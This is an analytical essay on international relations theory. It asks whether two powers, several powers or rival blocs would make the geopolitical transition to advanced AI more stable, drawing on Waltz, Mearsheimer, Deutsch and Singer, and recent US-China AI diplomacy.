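# Whether two powers, several powers or rival blocs make the transition to advanced AI more stable

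## Poles, blocs, stability and transitions

Since the 1960s, scholars of international relations have disagreed about whether a world of two great powers is safer than a world of several, mostly meaning safer from war between the great powers. The disagreement persists partly because history offers few cases and partly because the two sides have often used the same words for different things. It now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024), which compares China with the great powers of the past two centuries, cites research that puts China and the United States ahead of all other countries in AI and several other emerging technologies. If AI changes how much power each state has within years rather than generations, governments have reason to ask beforehand whether two rivals, several powers, or one group of states well ahead of the rest would be least likely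 to end in war during the transition.

### Poles and blocs

A *pole* is a state with far more power than all but a few others, so the rest must take it into account. *Polarity* is the number of poles in the international system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. A *bloc* is a group of states, such as NATO or the Warsaw Pact, that align their security or technology policy, usually around a pole.

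The number of blocs need not match the number of poles. Europe in 1914 had at least five great powers, but alliances and understandings had drawn them into two camps, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France, Russia and (more loosely) Britain on the other. The Cold War also had two camps, but in each of them one state was far more powerful than its allies. Calling both situations "bipolar" hides this difference, so some writers use *polarity* for how power is distributed and *polarisation* for how tightly states align. Usage is still loose. The Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering on security policy, uses "multipolarization" for both the spread of power to more states and the widening gap between their visions of world order.

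*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of bipolarity. A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile states are so much stronger than the others that each can defend itself alone. It is "cluster bipolar" when nearly all states belong to two hostile camps and few can act as go-betweens. Europe went through every combination in about fifty years. It had many powers and loose alignments after the First World War, many powers in two camps during the Second, two powers and two camps in the early 1950s, and two powers whose camps had begun to loosen by the early 1970s. These differences affected how the leading states treated their allies. In July 1914 Germany had one European ally and needed to keep it, so it let Austria-Hungary act as it chose against Serbia. In 1956 the United States needed Britain and France much less, and made them back down over the Suez Canal.

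Wayman also measured alignment. At roughly five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965, he counted each set of great powers that all had defence pacts with one another as one bloc, added the powers outside any bloc, and divided the sum by the total number of great powers. A value of 1.0 means there were no blocs. The lowest values came just before the First World War and during the Cold War. The correlation between this index and the share of power held by the top two states was 0.01, so in his data the concentration of power was almost unrelated to how tightly the great powers had allied. This result rests on about thirty observations, and other researchers did find that the two moved together within the Cold War.

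How tight the blocs appear also depends heavily on which states are counted. Wayman's index covers only great powers, and it shows the 1950s with the tightest blocs since the Napoleonic Wars. A count by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita covers all states and is affected by the growing number of independent countries. It shows the same decade as one of the four loosest. Wayman objects that Bueno de Mesquita's count for 1960 gives a cluster of Finland and Mongolia as much weight as NATO. Neither method would suit a bloc that forms around export rules for computer chips without a defence treaty.

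### How to count poles

The number of poles depends on how power is defined. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* describes one school that looks only at military power and another that also considers ideological appeal and how other states see the country. *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024) takes the military view, arguing that wealth and population show only what a state could build. Counting by reputation doesn't settle the number either, since in surveys for the Munich Security Conference, majorities in India recognised nine great powers, while majorities in Germany recognised three.

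The political scientist John Mearsheimer defines a great power as a state that could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state, and leave that state badly weakened even if it won. In the nuclear age, a great power must also have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on systems of three great powers, adopts this test and does not count Cold War China as a great power, because China had no assured ability to retaliate.

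Lind takes the states that scholars broadly accept as great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compares each with the leading state of its day. The middle half of her observations run from 17 to 45 per cent of the leader's GDP, and from 23 to 105 per cent of its military spending. Middle powers spent only 2 to 13 per cent as much as the leader. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 per cent of American GDP, so a state can sustain a rivalry for decades while far from parity. Wealth alone does not make a state a great power. Japan in 1980 was past Lind's economic threshold, but she does not count it because it spent only 6 per cent as much as the United States on its armed forces. Her ranges are only a guide, since they cover the middle half of the observations and a quarter of those for acknowledged great powers fall below the lower figure.

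Other scholars define polarity by shares of total power. By the usual thresholds, given in the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a system is unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two states jointly hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more. Wayman used a version of this rule, calling a system bipolar when the top two states held over half of the great powers' capabilities. By that measure, about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 were bipolar. The threshold looks too generous, because only about twenty of those years fall in the Cold War and most of the rest belong to a period for which historians usually list five or more great powers.

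The *effective number of powers* does without a cut-off. Square each state's share, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, and if *n* states are equal, dividing 1 by the sum gives *n*. If five states have 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the power, the squares are 0.16, 0.16, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.335. Dividing 1 by 0.335 gives about 3.0, although most people would still call that system bipolar.

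| Shares (per cent) | Held by the top two | Effective number | Everyday label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 10, 5, 5 | 80 | 3.0 | bipolar |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 67 | 3.0 | three-power |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 2.5 | unipolar |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 40 | 5.0 | multipolar |

The formula gives the first two rows the same value, though few people would consider them alike. The half-share rule doesn't separate them either, because any two of three equal powers hold two-thirds between them, so the second row would also count as bipolar. Lind's ranges would not settle the first row, since the state with 10 per cent has a quarter of the leader's share and, if the shares stood for GDP, would fall within her normal range for a great power. The first row looks bipolar because of the drop from 40 to 10. Hans Morgenthau, as Lind recounts, called the United States and the Soviet Union superpowers partly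 because of the gap between them and the next in rank, and neither the half-share rule nor the effective number measures that gap. Giving the shares themselves along with any count is therefore safer, though classifying a system still requires judgement. Of three analyses that the Stimson Center compares, one codes the system of 1919 as unipolar, another as multipolar with power evenly spread, and another as multipolar with a few states clearly ahead. Scholars are just as divided over whether today's world is bipolar.

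### What "stable" means

Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020) reviews research on the stability of international systems and attributes the field's contradictory conclusions to theorists' starting assumptions and simplified models. The word "stability" adds to the confusion because it has at least five meanings in this literature. Its main meaning, and the one that applies wherever the word is used alone, is the absence of war between great powers.

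A looser definition of stability is little war of any kind, and by that definition the answer depends on how war is measured. The multipolar years in Wayman's data made up 34 per cent of the period and saw 27 per cent of the interstate wars that involved great powers, a difference too small to mean much. But three-quarters of the wars that broke out in those years were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter in the bipolar years. Bipolarity therefore looks more stable when measured by months of fighting, though the number of wars differs little between the two systems. The Stimson Center reads the literature in almost the opposite way, finding more wars under multipolarity but mostly civil wars and small conflicts. Part of the difference arises because Wayman excluded civil wars. In *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, Nilsson (2021) examined how long wars lasted between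 1816 and 1992 and found initial support for the idea that wars last longer when there are more poles.

Stability can also mean that the existing distribution of power lasts. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* cites Kenneth Waltz, the best-known advocate of bipolarity, for distinguishing this from peace, the absence of war. The Cold War ended in 1991 without a war between its two poles, but its bipolar structure did not survive. Multipolarity in Europe lasted for centuries, with ruinous wars in each of them. Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected war to become rarer and less intense as a system moved away from two poles. But their definition of stability combined several conditions: no state becomes dominant, most states survive, and large wars do not happen.

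The remaining senses concern incentives. A situation has *crisis stability* if no state has a reason to strike first once a crisis begins. Europe lacked it in July 1914, because Russia's mobilisation led Germany to start its prepared war plan. *Arms-race stability* means that no state has a reason to arm faster to get ahead of a rival or to avoid falling behind. A system can be at peace without arms-race stability. Barry Posen, whom Lind quotes, described bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction", with each superpower obsessed by the other's moves. Someone could accept that description and still believe that two powers are the least likely to fight.

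### Deterrence

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear states it depends on *second-strike capability*, which means having forces that can retaliate after a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. When each of two sides has that capability, neither gains by attacking first, a condition called *mutual assured destruction* (MAD). MAD favours crisis stability, but it need not end an arms race, because each side may keep building to ensure that enough of its forces would survive. Some writers want a counterpart for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.

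A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to be stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. A state can have a motive for preventive war even when there is no crisis, if it believes the balance of power is shifting against it.

### Two meanings of transition

In the older literature, a *power transition* happens when one state overtakes another in power. Lind notes that scholars associate such shifts with a higher risk of crises and wars. Judging by her own figures, serious rivalry can begin long before the challenger catches up. In writing about AI, the *transition* is the period in which advanced AI changes the relative power of states. These discussions often refer to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and *superintelligence*,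 which is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Advanced AI could bring about a power transition in the older sense. A state with AGI could set large numbers of AI systems to work on production and research, enlarge its economy, and spend part of the gain on weapons. If the same systems also sped up AI research, an early lead might grow. How fast this would happen is unknown, but there is a precedent for quickly turning economic capacity into military power. The Stimson Center points out that the United States had the world's nineteenth-largest military in 1939 and by far the most powerful one five years later, after it turned its factories to war production. The United States already had those factories, but AI might also speed up economic growth itself, which is the slower step. If rivals acquired equally good systems soon afterwards, however, AI might do little to change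 the balance of power.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, at the far end of the range, is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. A government that believes a rival is a year or two from such a lead has a motive for preventive war, even if the belief is wrong.

There are four competing positions on what would make the transition safer. Waltz and those who follow him hold that two rivals are safest; Waltz (2000) argues that competition among several powers is more complicated because they are uncertain about their comparative strength. Deutsch and Singer's successors prefer several powers. A third school prefers one side to be clearly ahead. Lind cites William Wohlforth's argument that a single dominant state deters others from balancing against it and leaves little room for miscalculation, and the AI version of this argument replaces the single state with a leading bloc.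 The fourth position, which draws on power transition theorists such as Robert Gilpin, gives less weight to the number of powers than to how fast their relative strength is changing. On this view, two states growing at the same pace would have less to fear from each other than two states where one is about to pull ahead.

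## The case for two rival powers

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that four features of the Soviet-American rivalry together kept violence between the great powers within limits. Many scholars in the early 1960s thought instead that a contest between two superpowers was especially dangerous. Hans Morgenthau, for instance, worried that no third power remained to oppose whichever side turned aggressive.

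### Waltz's four features

Waltz argued that a world of two powers has no peripheries, because neither power can safely ignore what happens anywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union could each do the other more harm than any third state could, so whatever one gained or lost mattered to the other. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called the dispute over Czechoslovakia a quarrel in a faraway country between people of whom the British knew nothing. Waltz observed that President Truman could hardly have spoken of Korea that way in 1950. Britain in the 1930s could also hope that France would bear most of the pressure from Germany, but neither superpower had a third state to rely on against the other.

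The rivalry also extended beyond military matters. Americans worried about Soviet economic growth as well as the Soviet army, and Waltz recalled that Richard Nixon, as vice president, had praised the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation as a Cold War victory. Waltz thought this breadth was useful because a government that watches its rival's economy, science and armed forces is unlikely to fall far behind without noticing. When there are several powers, it is often unclear who threatens whom, so a change that endangers one state may not worry the others.

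Waltz counted constant pressure and recurrent crises in favour of the two-power world. A crisis happens when one state tries to change something and another resists, so a period without crises may mean only that nobody is resisting. In 1936, for example, German troops marched into the Rhineland and France looked to Britain to take the lead. Waltz preferred a large crisis now to a small war later, but his argument works only if one side backs down before the crisis becomes a war.

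The remaining feature was the two powers' preponderance. They were far enough ahead of everyone else to absorb shocks that might have upset a balance among several equals. Between 1945 and 1964 the European empires broke up, dozens of new states appeared, and Britain and France acquired nuclear weapons, yet the same two states still led.

Waltz drew all four features from a single case, the Cold War, which was then less than twenty years old. The article alone is therefore not enough to show whether any two leading powers would behave this way or whether the behavior depended on the particular leaders, geography and weapons of these two. He needed a more general argument, which he supplied fifteen years later.

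### One rival, and one's own resources

*Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above states to protect them. A state that fears a stronger rival can build up its own forces and economy (internal balancing) or find allies (external balancing). With several great powers, alliances are tempting because they take less time and effort than internal balancing, but their value depends on what the allies do when war comes. With two great powers, no ally is strong enough to make much difference, so each has to rely on its own effort.

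That dependence on one's own resources is central to Waltz's case. With two powers, a government can order more missiles without waiting for a partner to agree, and it has to estimate the strength and intentions of only one serious rival. With several powers, it must also judge how well each coalition would hold together, which Waltz later singled out as especially hard. Two powers should therefore adjust to each other faster and make fewer large mistakes.

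Internal balancing may also keep two rival powers closer in strength. The weaker one has no other great power to recruit, so it can catch up only by mobilising its own resources. John Mearsheimer makes this point in *Back to the Future* (1990), an article that predicted trouble in Europe after the Cold War. The second-strongest of several powers may rely on allies instead, in which case the gap between it and the leader stays open.

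### Fewer pairs, fewer imbalances, fewer misjudgements

Mearsheimer gives three reasons for preferring two powers. The simplest is that fewer pairs of powers could go to war. Among *n* powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make one pair, three make three, and five make ten. If each pair independently had a 1 per cent chance of war in a given year, the yearly risk of war would be 1 per cent with two powers and about 9.6 per cent with five. But this comparison assumes that all pairs are equally likely to go to war. If the one pair in a two-power world were ten times as likely to do so as the average pair among five, the advantage would disappear.

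Mearsheimer's historical count has a similar weakness. He lists six significant conflicts between pairs of European states before the First World War and thirteen before the Second. Yet he names five major powers in both periods, so the number of poles cannot explain why the conflicts doubled. Most of the increase came from disputes involving smaller states, such as Romania's with Hungary. He would reply that two superpowers keep their smaller allies from fighting each other. They mostly did, although Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, fought over Cyprus in 1974.

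His next reason is that power is more often lopsided when there are several great powers. Two of them can gang up on a third state, as Germany and the Soviet Union did against Poland in 1939. One can also bully a weaker neighbour, as Germany did when it made Czechoslovakia give up the Sudetenland in 1938. Other states could in principle unite against the aggressor, but *Back to the Future* describes several things that get in their way:

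- Geography may keep them from applying pressure. The Soviet Union had no border with Czechoslovakia and so no direct way to send it troops.
- Each may try to shift the cost of resistance onto the others.
- Some may stand aside in the hope that two dangerous neighbours will exhaust each other.
- Some may not see that they are targets until the aggressor has already won its first victories.
- Diplomacy takes time, and an aggressor may decide to strike before the coalition is ready.

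Mearsheimer's last reason is that governments are less likely to misjudge each other when there are only two rival powers. Two lasting opponents gradually learn how far each can push the other. When partners and enemies keep changing, those lessons lose their value and governments have to learn new limits. Governments may also misjudge who will join a war. Before 1914 Germany was unsure whether Britain would fight, and it did not foresee American entry. Mearsheimer cites evidence that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried to avert war once British intentions became clear. If he had known earlier, Germany might have been more cautious.

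Mearsheimer, however, credited the long peace after 1945 to the superpowers' rough military equality and their nuclear weapons as well as to bipolarity, and wrote that nobody could say precisely how much each cause mattered. He thought equality made both two-power and many-power systems safer, though the political scientist Dale Copeland later disputed this for two-power systems. Mearsheimer also used equality to explain two long stretches without a major European war, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. Europe had several great powers in both periods, and each lasted almost as long as the Cold War had by 1990. If equality can keep the peace among five states for four decades, the number of powers matters less than the argument from pairs implies.

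In *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990), a shorter version of his argument for *The Atlantic*, Mearsheimer wrote that no empirical study gave conclusive support to his view and that his case rested chiefly on deduction. Europe had always had several great powers before 1945, so it had no earlier two-power period for comparison. Ancient examples include Athens and Sparta, and Rome and Carthage, pairs that fought ruinous wars. Mearsheimer set these aside because the records are too sketchy, which is reasonable, but it leaves the Cold War as nearly the only two-power period he can use as evidence.

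His forecast did not provide the missing test either, because its main scenario assumed that NATO would dissolve and American forces would leave, and neither happened. He expected Europe to become substantially more violent once it returned to several powers, and he listed civil war in Yugoslavia as a distinct possibility. That war came within a year or so. Supporters can point to the later wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine, and critics to the continued peace among Germany, France and Britain, but none of this happened under the conditions he described.

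### Chain gangs and passed bucks

Waltz's argument also rests on two opposite mistakes that states can make with their allies when there are several great powers. *Chain-ganging* happens when a state needs an ally so much that it joins a war the ally started. *Buck-passing* happens when a state leaves others to resist a threat. Waltz saw chain-ganging in 1914, when Germany followed Austria-Hungary, and buck-passing in the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler.

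A theory that fits both a policy and its opposite does not explain why a government chose one of them. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to fix this by adding governments' beliefs about war to the theory. If leaders expect attackers to win quickly, they fear that an ally will collapse within weeks, so they commit to it in advance and fight from the first day. If leaders expect defenders to hold out, they can wait, because the ally will probably survive for a time and the attacker will weaken itself by fighting.

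| Prevailing belief | Several great powers | Two great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | Chain-ganging | Neither mistake |
| Defence has the advantage | Buck-passing | Neither mistake |

Before 1914 most European leaders remembered short, decisive wars and expected another. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for a rapid victory over France before the army turned on Russia. Because this left few troops in the east, Germany depended on Austria-Hungary to hold the Russians, and so it ran risks to keep its ally strong. France also worried about its ally. Russia had given it only lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and French leaders concluded that being abandoned was a worse danger than being drawn into a Balkan war. When Austria mobilised part of its army in late 1912, the Russians wanted an excuse for their own caution. They repeatedly tried to get Raymond Poincaré,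 then head of the French government, to say that he would not support them in a war over Serbia, but he refused.

By the late 1930s the same governments had concluded from the trench warfare of the First World War that defenders had the advantage. Britain and France each left much of the burden of deterring Germany to the other. Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks on other countries' behalf, and later that year he made a pact with Hitler. According to Christensen and Snyder, leaders had the military facts almost exactly wrong both times, believing in attack in 1914, when defenders had the advantage, and in defence in the late 1930s, when conditions had become much better for attackers.

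Neither mistake should arise between two superpowers. A superpower does not need a reckless small ally to survive, and it cannot leave its allies to deal with the other superpower, since none of them could hold out alone. The reasoning is persuasive, but Christensen and Snyder's case studies cover only the two world wars, so the right-hand column of the table rests on deduction.

Christensen and Snyder's evidence also shows that the number of powers cannot fully explain how states behave. Germany threatened to overturn the balance of power among much the same states in 1914 and 1938, but the others reacted in opposite ways on the two occasions because their beliefs about attack and defence had changed. Christensen and Snyder concluded that since governments can rarely choose how many great powers there are, they should work on what they can partly control, such as military technology and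 their own assumptions about it.

### Overreaction and the fear of relative loss

The habits that keep two rivals alert can also make them overreact. If every place matters to their rivalry, a coup in a poor and distant country may look like a defeat for one side, which then spends money and loses lives trying to reverse it. Waltz accepted this in *Theory of International Politics*. He thought overreaction was the typical danger with two powers and misjudgement the typical danger with several. He considered overreaction the lesser evil because misjudgement can let a threat grow until the great powers have to fight each other, while overreaction leads, at worst, to unnecessary spending and some limited wars.

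That reply is sound if the only question is whether the great powers fight each other. It is much less reassuring for people in the countries where the limited wars are fought, since the wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions. It also assumes that limited wars stay limited and that a hurried arms programme does no harm beyond its cost. Historical evidence can test whether the first assumption held during the Cold War, while the second depends on the technology.

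Waltz's position also contains a puzzle. If small allies hardly affect the balance between two superpowers, neither superpower should need to overreact when an ally wavers. Christensen and Snyder conclude that a superpower should spend only as much as the ally is worth, and they blame Cold War overreaction mainly on domestic politics and mistaken ideas. They call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea". Their explanation makes the theory more consistent but harder to test, because a supporter can attribute any restraint to the two-power structure and any excess to politicians.

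Two rivals also tend to treat every gain by one as a loss for the other. Waltz agreed, and thought this helped because it makes each respond promptly. But it makes cooperation harder. Suppose an agreement would give one state three units of benefit and the other state two units. If they are the only states that matter, the second falls one unit behind its rival and may refuse. If there are three more powers outside the agreement that gain nothing, the second state pulls two units ahead of each of them and has more reason to accept.

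Defenders of bipolarity can answer that two rivals learn to coexist. Mearsheimer wrote that the rules between two rivals settle over time, but he also called the peace after 1945 precarious at first and dated its major crises in Europe to before 1963. On that account, the learning took almost two decades. If AI changes relative power within a few years, two rivals may go through the dangerous early period without reaching a calmer one.

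### One agreement between two AI powers

Waltz also gave a reason to think two powers can cooperate despite their rivalry. He argued in 1979 that the difficulty of bargaining grows faster than the number of parties. More parties mean more pairs that have to reach terms, and usually more varied interests. Each of two parties can expect about half the benefit of a bargain, while each of six can expect about a sixth and so has less reason to put effort into negotiating. Every party must also watch all the others for cheating and private deals. Two states inspecting each other directly would need two sets of inspections, but five would need twenty, since each would have four others to check.

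Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison applied the idea of a two-party bargain to AI in "The Path to AI Arms Control" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). They described the United States and China as the only AI superpowers and argued that this gave them a brief opportunity to agree on limits to the most dangerous uses. Their argument depended on no other country being able to train the most advanced systems.

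In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued for more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". His case for communication between the two leading powers was more modest than Waltz's claim that two powers are safer than several. The two governments later planned a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan explains in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She therefore compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidental escalation.

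So far, the two governments have tried a channel for reporting incidents, which is easier than limiting AI development. The channel needs only someone willing to report and someone to answer. Limits would require each government to make its own companies comply and to convince the other that they had. Fewer inspections are needed when there are only two parties, but each inspection is still just as difficult.

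Fear of relative loss is also visible in this rivalry. Lonergan quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the commanding heights of science and technology. She also finds that both governments worry about the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason to talk even while they compete. That shared worry could support an agreement on nuclear command, where each can see that an accident would hurt both. It would help much less with limits on AI capability itself, because a government that expects the winner to take everything will suspect that any limit favours its rival. And if a third country could build the same systems, Washington and Beijing would each have to ask whether a joint limit would let that country catch up.

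## The case for several powers

A third country with comparable AI would complicate any deal between Washington and Beijing, but it might also make war between them less likely. Deutsch and Singer made the general argument for this in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), published the same year as Waltz's defence of two powers. Writers on the balance of power had long believed that more powers mean fewer and milder wars. Deutsch and Singer tried to explain why, using the number of relationships each state has and how much attention it can give to any one of them.

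### Cross-cutting ties

Deutsch and Singer counted each pair of great powers as an opportunity for states to deal with each other, while Mearsheimer later counted it as a possible war. With only two powers, a quarrel over trade adds to a quarrel over territory, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy in everything. With five, a government may oppose another over a border and still need its help over tariffs. As Wayman explains the argument, these cross-cutting ties make any hostility less likely to become implacable.

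Wayman adds that states with tolerable relations with both sides can act as go-betweens. They can offer a neutral place to meet, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy. But he points out that outsiders can also exploit cross-cutting quarrels. The Soviet Union, unpopular in much of the Arab world because of its communism, gained influence there by arming militant governments against Israel.

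All these benefits depend on the powers being only loosely aligned, and having many powers does not guarantee that. Europe in 1914 had ten pairs of great powers, but the powers had split into two camps, which left few states free to mediate.

### Divided attention

A government has limited time, money and expertise for foreign affairs. If there are N powers and it divides these resources equally among its rivals, each rival gets 1/(N − 1) of them, which is all of them with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 40 per cent, a government that divided its attention equally could reach it with one or two rivals but not with four.

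Whether more powers then mean less war depends on how the risk rises with attention. The table compares three possibilities. The last two columns give the number of pairs times the risk in each pair, with the two-power system set to 1.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Pairs above a 40 per cent minimum | Total risk if proportional to attention | Total risk if proportional to attention squared |
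|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 0 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

If the risk of conflict between two powers is proportional to the attention they give each other, five powers face two and a half times the total risk of two, because the number of pairs grows faster than the attention within each pair shrinks. Deutsch and Singer's conclusion therefore holds only if conflict requires a minimum level of attention or if risk falls faster than attention does. Even with a minimum, going from two powers to three can increase the risk, since all three pairs in the example are still above it.

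A government also need not divide its attention equally. Before 1914 France concentrated on Germany, although Europe had several other great powers. A crisis can also concentrate attention quickly. Britain entered the war just twelve days after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. Deutsch and Singer's defenders could answer that concentrating on one rival is riskier for a state that has several, because the others may take advantage. That risk is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than a fixed limit on attention would be.

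### Diluted arms races

Deutsch and Singer applied the same reasoning to arms races, using a model by the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson. In a common form of the model, the rate at which one side arms is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here *x* is that side's armaments, *y* is its rival's, *k* is how strongly it reacts to the rival, *a* is how much its own costs restrain it, and *g* is its standing grievance. If both sides have the same *k* and *a*, the race runs out of control when *k* is larger than *a*. But with several powers, each state may see only part of a rival's build-up as aimed at itself, and so react less strongly to it.

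Suppose one power adds 12 missiles, and every other power matches the part it believes is aimed at it. A single rival would add 12, two rivals would add 6 each, and four would add 3 each. More powers make the race between any two of them milder, but the rivals still add 12 missiles in total. That total falls only if governments ignore increases as small as 3.

Missiles can also change targets, so a cautious government might match all 12, in which case four rivals would add 48 between them. Dilution should work best for forces tied to one frontier, such as fortifications, and worst for forces that can threaten anyone. An advanced AI system is probably closer to the second kind, since its owner could use the same system against any rival. Deutsch and Singer wrote in a footnote that their argument left out radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. If AI brings such a change,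 their conclusion may not hold.

### Coalitions against a would-be dominator

A state that tries to dominate several others may unite them against it. Among five equal powers, an aggressor could face a coalition four times as strong as itself, while a state with one equal rival faces an opponent of equal strength. The Stimson Center lists such defensive coalitions as an advantage of multipolarity. It also cites Dale Copeland's argument that when there are several great powers, each is warier of starting a war it might lose.

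Three powers are a special case. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes an argument by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that three equal powers should be peaceful. If A conquered B, C would face a rival with twice its own resources and would have no other great power to turn to. C should therefore help B from the start, and A, knowing this, should not attack. The article concludes the opposite, because any two of the three can join against the third, which then has nobody left to ally with. Each therefore has to fear a friendship between the other two.

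Unequal strength gives the weaker states a reason to unite. In an example that the article takes from the political scientist Randall Schweller, A has nine points of power, B has six and C has three. The members of a winning coalition divide the loser's points:

| Coalition | Defeated state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A 11, B 7 |
| A and C | B | A 13, C 5 |
| B and C | A | B 12, C 6 |

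C gains the most by joining B against A. But B then has twice C's strength and C has no partner left, so a coalition can stop one dominator and produce another. The article finds three-power systems more prone to general war than any other kind, but its evidence is three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China. That is too little for a general rule, but it suggests that advocates of several powers should not assume three powers would behave like five.

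Deutsch and Singer accepted that coalitions would not preserve a system of several powers forever, because over time some states absorb others. They cited the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. They still considered a tight two-power system much more unstable, in both the short and the long run. They saw multipolarity as a way to gain time to find a more dependable basis for peace. An AI transition lasting a decade or two might end before this slow elimination mattered, unless AI made it easier for one state to absorb another.

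### Misjudgement and Rosecrance's compromise

Waltz accepted that a government facing several powers would divide its attention among them, but he expected this to cause miscalculation. A government that gives a rival a quarter of its attention may be too busy either to attack that rival or to notice an attack coming. The dispute is partly about how leaders respond to uncertainty. Copeland expects leaders to be careful when they don't know who will join a war, but in 1914 Germany was unsure whether Britain would fight and went to war anyway. Waltz later softened his objection, writing in a 1993 article quoted by the Stimson Center that nuclear weapons restore much of the simplicity that multipolarity removes. A leader who expects nuclear retaliation has less need to know which states would join the other side.

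Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, looked for a compromise between the two systems. According to the summary in Haas (1970), *International Subsystems*, he expected several powers to have fewer arms races and be less obsessed with any one rival, but to have more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. With two powers, he expected many crises, brinkmanship and no chance of détente. The prediction about détente soon proved wrong, as the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972.

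Rosecrance proposed a "bi-multipolar" system that would combine features of both. Two leading states would restrain conflicts elsewhere, while other powers would mediate between them and act as a buffer. The two leaders would need enough common interest to restrain others together, but if they agreed too closely they could impose their wishes on everyone else. The other powers would need enough independence to refuse them. Haas noted in 1970 that hardly anyone had tested this proposal or the rival theories behind it. Still, it describes AI better than Deutsch and Singer's world of equals does. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026) puts the combined share of the United States and China at over 70 per cent of the previous year's global AI investment.

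### Bloc-building against China

In 2023, the Stimson Center used the case for several powers to advise Washington. It described the world as "unbalanced" multipolarity, in which the United States and China lead but states such as India, Japan, Germany and Turkey also matter. The Biden administration was then building a coalition of democracies against China, with closer military cooperation, limits on technology exports and supply chains that avoided Chinese suppliers. The Stimson Center argued that this approach treated a world of several powers as a new Cold War and might raise the risk of direct conflict.

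It argues in part that such a coalition would be hard to assemble. According to figures it quotes from the foreign-policy analyst Mark Leonard, the American and communist camps produced 88 per cent of world GDP in 1950, while the same groups of countries now produce 57 per cent. Many governments outside both camps do not want to join either side. Brazil's finance minister called his country "too big to be choosing partners".

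Wayman distinguishes the number of powers from the tightness of their camps, which helps explain why such a coalition could also be dangerous. He expected tight camps to make war more frequent, because they leave few go-betweens, and expected wars to be larger when the leading states depend on their allies. If several powers split into two camps, they would face both problems, as Europe did in 1914. The Stimson Center also quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who sees little reason to think polarity by itself affects the chance of war. If he is right, Washington's alliance policy may matter more than whether India or Japan counts as a pole.

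As an alternative, the Stimson Center recommends working with countries individually or in small groups, making trade agreements with many countries and letting allies take more responsibility for their own defence. It judges this policy mainly by American interests and, like Waltz, is willing to accept small wars if great-power war becomes less likely. Allies that build up their own forces might alarm their neighbours. The warning about blocs is plausible, but the Stimson Center supports it with theory and analogy rather than with cases where a looser policy prevented a war.

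### Several powers in AI

Having several AI-capable states could make it harder for any one to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If there are only two powers and one falls behind, nobody else can restrain the leader. A leader among five powers has to overpower four others, which can combine their resources. If the leader has 40 units of computing power and the others have 15 each, none of them can match it alone, but together they have 60.

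But pooling computing power is harder than combining armies. Four armies can attack from four directions without sharing their secrets, but four weaker AI systems may be unable to match one better system. To use their 60 units on a single system, the four states would have to agree where to build it, who would control it and how to stop a member from stealing it. They would also need to begin early, because if the leader's AI was already speeding up its own research, a coalition with more computing power in total might still fall further behind. And if even a small lead let one state disable its opponents' defences, having four opponents instead of one would make little difference.

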